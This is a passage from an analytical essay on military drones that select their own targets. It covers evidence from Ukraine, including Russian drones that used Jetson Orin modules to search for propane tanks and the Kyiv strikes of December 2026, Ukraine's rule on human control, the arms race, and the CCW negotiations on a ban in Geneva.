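The drones had cameras but no antennas, and according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Each carried a Jetson Orin module. The investigators could read its contents because nobody had encrypted it, a lapse that Katola (2026) also stressed in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. They found images of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it had learned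 to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. From this evidence, the officials concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that it was then meant to find a target there by itself, most likely the tanks.

Investigators in Libya never had readable code, which can reveal what a drone was built to do without anyone having to trust a brochure. However, the Ukrainians have not published the code. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The finding about the code relies on the word of officials from a country at war, so it calls for some caution, though the confirmed hardware makes it credible.

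It is harder to say whether this drone chose its target in the letter's sense. A person picked the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only picked the point to aim at, much as a cruise missile might. If the tank was the target, nobody selected it before the drone did. The second description fits better, because the drone had no lock from a pilot and had to search the scene for something that matched its training. But it could select a target only within an area about the size of a forecourt. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

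The drone was also looking for tanks of gas, and it killed three people by crashing on the way. Unlike the quadcopters in the letter, it did not select people to kill. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing these drones on the city since May, against petrol stations and military recruitment centres.

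### Kyiv, December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, pilots still remotely controlled Russia's jet-powered drones over Kyiv. SpaceX had cut off Russia's unauthorised Starlink terminals in February, and Russian engineers replaced them with mesh radios, which pass a signal from drone to drone until it reaches an aircraft far beyond normal radio range. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre. Russia released footage of the strike on 29 September. One jet drone dived on the building while another circled nearly three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, gave this explanation and specifically ruled out anything more exotic.

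Beskrestnov's different explanation of the daytime attack of 2 December therefore carries some weight. Jet drones hit central Kyiv that day, damaging the opera house and the German embassy. *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026) gives the toll as 10 killed and 59 injured, and *Ukraine war latest* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) puts the number of jet drones at 35. According to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), Beskrestnov argued that the city now had one system to jam satellite navigation and another to jam radio control. With both operating, he argued, the drones fell back on their own guidance and target-acquisition systems and struck essentially "anywhere".

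His evidence was the scattered pattern of the hits, which could have other causes. For example, a drone that has lost its position may come down in the wrong place without having selected a target. "Autonomous guidance" can mean software that recognises a building and attacks it, or software that only tries to reach a set of coordinates without satellites. Beskrestnov said that Shaheds, the family of long-range drones used in the attack, normally respond to a lost link by searching for a target until the fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different algorithm on 2 December. If that algorithm brings the drone down on whatever lies below, it is indiscriminate, but it hardly counts as choosing a target. No published analysis of wreckage from that day has established whether the drones chose their targets.

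In further attacks, on 3 December, a jet drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre in the Obolon district, and another killed one person in a block of flats. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarised a Financial Times report from the same day that Russia was increasingly using AI target detection over Kyiv to get round the jamming. The FT relied on analysts and Ukrainian officials, including Beskrestnov, so its report is only partly independent support. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter of 5 December, reports the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin's view that Russia flies these missions by day, when the drones are easier to shoot down, to calibrate their optical guidance and study the results in footage that residents post online. A wish to terrorise people at work could also explain the daytime flights.

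### Ukraine's rule and the verdicts of 2025

Ukraine's official position is that a human decides on each attack, but accounts of the rule vary. Small Wars Journal describes a prohibition on AI in the final stage of interception, which, taken literally, would outlaw the last-mile guidance that Ukraine buys by the thousand. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of *humans*, which is more consistent with what Ukraine does. Officials at the embassy event said that the government was talking with arms companies about how to loosen the rule.

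The rule has not stopped experiments. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza, which noted that no deaths had been reported. If those tests are aimed at equipment, they may be consistent with a ban that protects only people, but the Chasiv Yar test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, would violate such a ban.

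Two assessments from 2025 were sceptical of the whole subject, and one of them is now out of date. In its study of Ukraine, CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", chiefly because the technology was not good enough, and that humans still made every decision to engage. CSIS's own later work on the V2U contradicts this, as do the Zaporizhzhia drones, and if Kokhanovskyy is right, there was already an exception before CSIS published its study.

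The Institute for the Study of War made the more limited claim in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. The Molniya and the Hornet have since made that claim out of date for last-mile guidance and for software that suggests targets, but it remains more accurate for self-targeting drones. Kramer's sources still called the system in the Zaporizhzhia drone experimental, and Meduza observed in August 2026 that armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The reports from Kyiv in December may be the first sign of a change, but they are a few days old and rely largely on one adviser's interpretation of where the drones fell.

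In late November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN made a similar distinction. They said Russia was already using drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on automatically and continue after losing contact, but they cited Ukrainian intelligence for the reports of weapons that search for and choose their own targets. They thought that only one step remained before humans became unnecessary, and that there was no technical obstacle to it because existing hardware and software could already do the whole job. In their view, an error rate of 25% would not matter to an army that could send enough drones.

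## The arms race, cheap weapons and the proposed ban

An army that tolerates a high error rate needs a great many cheap drones, and the signatories of the 2015 letter expected armies to get them. They predicted that a global arms race would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and called for a ban to prevent it.

### The arms race

The signatories thought a race "virtually inevitable" if *any* major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, and Russia has done so. Its later V2U drones carried no modem, so they probably chose their own targets, and by the summer of 2026 Russia was testing self-targeting drones on the city of Zaporizhzhia.

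It is harder to say how far the United States and China have gone. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it aimed to offset China's advantage in numbers. But an "autonomous system" here might do no more than fly itself to a target that a person has picked. Replicator is therefore good evidence of a race for cheap drones, but weaker evidence of a race for drones that choose what to attack. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and China already owns the radar-hunting Harpy. Neither fact shows that China has fielded a drone that recognises and attacks people.

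By 2022, more than a dozen nations were developing highly capable autonomous weapons for use in the air, at sea and on land, according to Russell, who was then arguing for a ban. These programmes don't necessarily amount to an arms race, in which countries build weapons because their rivals are building them.

Russia and Ukraine fit that description. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote that both were "racing toward" full autonomy, and that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years. She feared that battlefield incentives would push aside human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety. Ukraine's talks with arms companies about loosening its rule on human control suggest that this has begun.

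But the race started with smaller powers, whereas the signatories seem to have imagined a great power taking the lead and the rest of the world following. A Turkish company was advertising the Kargu-2's autonomous mode before either army in Ukraine had anything similar. If the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is right about the test near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine sent out self-targeting quadcopters about a year before observers saw a Russian swarm in May 2025. Ukraine was not a major military power in 2015. Its engineers wanted drones that could get past Russian jammers, and Russian engineers wanted drones that could get past Ukrainian jammers. The two countries would probably have entered this race even if Washington and Beijing had shown no interest in the technology.

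This doesn't refute the prediction, because the signatories never claimed that only a great power could start a race. But it does make "virtually inevitable" hard to believe on the evidence so far. The two armies in Ukraine jam each other's radios every day, which gives them a reason to remove the pilot. Countries at peace don't have that reason, so the armies' behaviour is a poor guide to what everyone else would have done. Outside Ukraine, the best evidence for a *global* race is the rivalry that Hicks described, which is mostly over how many weapons each side has.

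### The "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow"

The signatories compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs because, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no expensive or hard-to-get materials. They argued that every significant military power would therefore be able to mass-produce them cheaply, and that it would then be "only a matter of time" before the weapons reached the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

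The letter was right about the materials. The Jetson Orin, the small computer that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones, costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Kramer that it was a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company does not sell it in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely. Even so, Russia has put the computer into several types of weapon.

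The software is also cheap, because once somebody has trained it, perhaps on thousands of images, it can be copied for nothing. A drone that fails to explode may even give the enemy a copy, since the module that the Ukrainians examined was unencrypted. The comparison with a Kalashnikov is less apt in terms of how long the weapon lasts, because the rifle can fire for decades, while a drone of this kind destroys itself in its first attack.

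Russia and Ukraine also mass-produce attack drones, but the ones they launch by the thousand each month, such as the Molniya and the Hornet, mostly strike targets that a human has chosen. Among drones that choose their own targets, Russia's V2U has the highest figure. The 2025 reports on it imply roughly 900 to 1,500 launches a month, though a person may have chosen the targets for the ones with modems. Still, the two kinds of drone differ little in manufacture. The drones that Russia tested on Zaporizhzhia were Molniyas with a better computer and different software, so Russia could probably mass-produce self-targeting drones without building a new factory.

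Exports are harder to assess. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives more than ten countries as customers for the Kargu. The entry is a machine-written summary of Turkish press reports from June 2025, and some of the headlines it lists mention only a "second export", perhaps of the version with an armour-piercing warhead. Even if the higher figure is right, it counts countries that own a drone with a self-targeting mode, whether or not their armies have switched the mode on. It is also far short of the spread of the Kalashnikov, of which there are tens of millions.

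The most alarming part of the comparison concerns armed groups. Ordinary piloted drones spread to such groups very quickly. Within two years of the letter, Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul. These were cheap drones that terrorists used to kill people, but they don't meet the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon because a pilot chose every target.

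In none of the documented cases from Libya or Ukraine did a terrorist or rebel group attack with a weapon that chose its own target. Libya comes closest, because the forces that may have operated the Kargu-2 there included militias, but they were fighting for the UN-recognised government, and nobody has established which mode the drones were in. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, mentions growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Sudan, the Middle East and Ukraine. Sudan's army is fighting a paramilitary force, so any use there could well be by an armed group, but she names no weapon, user or incident.

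The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that there has been none, given how little investigators could establish even in Libya. Armed groups may also have had little need for self-targeting drones so far, because a piloted drone works against people who have no jammers. Self-targeting drones would be more attractive to an assassin who wanted to be far away when the drone struck, with no radio signal to trace.

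The signatories also feared that dictators would use autonomous weapons to control their own people. Authoritarian Russia has used such weapons, but in the known cases it attacked another country rather than its own people.

### Could a ban work?

Within days of the letter, Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argued there that states should not ban killer robots. Kerr's *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice* quotes his view that "no letter, UN declaration, or even a formal ban" would stop people building them. According to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he wanted people to ask instead whether armed robots might perform better than armed humans and so cause fewer casualties. He concluded that engineers should work on making the robots ethical, since people would build them anyway.

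In the same magazine that August, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied that these two arguments contradict each other. If nobody can stop a rogue government from building autonomous weapons, nobody can make it build *ethical* ones either, and checking that a weapon always behaves ethically is surely harder than checking that it doesn't exist. They also noted that the case for robots depends on the premise that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries often break the laws of war. It would be odd to believe that and also trust dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those laws.

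This is a strong reply to Ackerman's proposal, but it doesn't resolve his doubt about enforcement. One could accept that ethical robots are unenforceable and conclude that a ban is too. The signatories answered that treaties against chemical and biological weapons had largely succeeded, with the support of chemists and biologists. Patrick Lin, a philosopher sympathetic to a ban, still found it hard to imagine one working. He told Gizmodo, in remarks that Stanford CIS's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reproduces, that any AI research could be "co-opted into the service of war", from self-driving cars to chatbots.

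Events since then have mostly strengthened the doubt about enforcement. Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than chemical weapons, which inspectors can find by testing for the chemical. The Jetson Orin is a legal product with thousands of harmless uses, and a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not its software is choosing the target. The landmine ban, which Walsh had cited as a precedent, has also become less reassuring. ThePrint noted in March 2026 that several European countries had recently left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, so a ban can apparently lose members even after decades if they begin to fear an invasion.

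However, nobody has tried a ban on autonomous weapons, so the spread of these drones doesn't prove that one would have failed. Ukraine's prohibition is the closest thing to a trial. It did not prevent the reported test near Chasiv Yar. But if it is why Ukraine apparently did not repeat the test, a rule with no inspectors or outside penalties had some effect on an army fighting for its country's survival.

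Kerr answered Ackerman differently, with an argument that does not depend on enforcement. He thought the signatories had changed the question from whether a ban would work to whether it is right to let a machine decide to kill. Murder laws do not stop every murder, but few people see that as a reason to repeal them. This is a good argument for having a ban, but it does little to help a government that wants to know whether its neighbour will comply.

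### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian case more carefully than Ackerman had. In an August 2015 article for IEEE Spectrum, listed by Georgia Tech (2015), he argued that autonomous weapons might cause fewer civilian deaths and less property damage than human soldiers do, and that calling for an outright ban was therefore premature. The signatories had accepted part of this in the letter, agreeing that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines. But they feared that it would also make going to war easier, so a weapon that killed fewer civilians per battle could still kill more overall.

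Some experts now go further than Arkin. According to Kramer, they argue that future weapons should be *required* to carry AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, whereas a drone with a camera and recognition software can at least make a decision before it strikes.

The comparison with a shell is fair, but it assumes that the people who program the drone want to avoid civilians. Russia's test drones in Zaporizhzhia were apparently searching for propane tanks, and better recognition software would only have made them better at finding those. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had raised this problem with Ackerman, and the case supports them more than it supports him. A single fatal crash can't settle Arkin's question about averages, because it doesn't show how often human pilots make similar mistakes.

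### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* treated the 2015 letter as the start of an unstoppable process. The process has been long. States agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, states replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Over the next five years, the group mainly produced 11 non-binding guiding principles. At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, Switzerland (2021), speaking for itself and 15 other countries, said that the conclusion of the group's latest work had "disappointed us deeply".

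In 2023 states gave the group a more specific task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so both camps could agree to the task without deciding which it would be. The Dutch chair then spent three years revising a draft, known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft by September 2026. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general.

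The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, and it easily passed one on autonomous weapons in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A majority achieves very little under the CCW, where any one member can block a decision.

The expert group reached consensus on its text on 4 September. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* described it as the first global accord on the subject, defining lethal autonomous weapons and affirming the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, and said that the United States, Russia and their allies had spent the week trying to weaken it. This is a serious gap compared with the 2015 letter, which gave a quadcopter that hunts people as its example.

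### The review conference of November 2026

The group's mandate was due to expire at the end of the year, so the CCW's members had to use their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to decide what came next. By the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge reports that big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed one. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

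The most important of those words was "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that some countries had objected to it and that everyone had settled on "elaborate" instead. The members agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and to carry out this work over the next two years. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Thöni said the work should establish which weapons states can already forbid under the laws of war and which they can only regulate.

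He called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and evidence that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry went a little further, describing the outcome as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Stop Killer Robots coalition called it "a watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to a binding treaty. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using AI to find targets, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the technology was "racing ahead".

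Both descriptions are defensible. Elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating *elements* of one, which was all that states had agreed to in 2023. But a state that wants no treaty has given up almost nothing, because it can take part for two years, insist on a declaration without legal force, and block anything stronger at the end. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding treaty concluded by 2026, but the new timetable runs to late 2028, thirteen years after the letter.

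Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider negotiating outside the CCW, so that no single country would have a veto. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and had a treaty within about a year. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could include most of the 98 states and stigmatise the weapons for everyone else. It would probably not include Russia, the one major power known to have sent self-targeting drones into a war.
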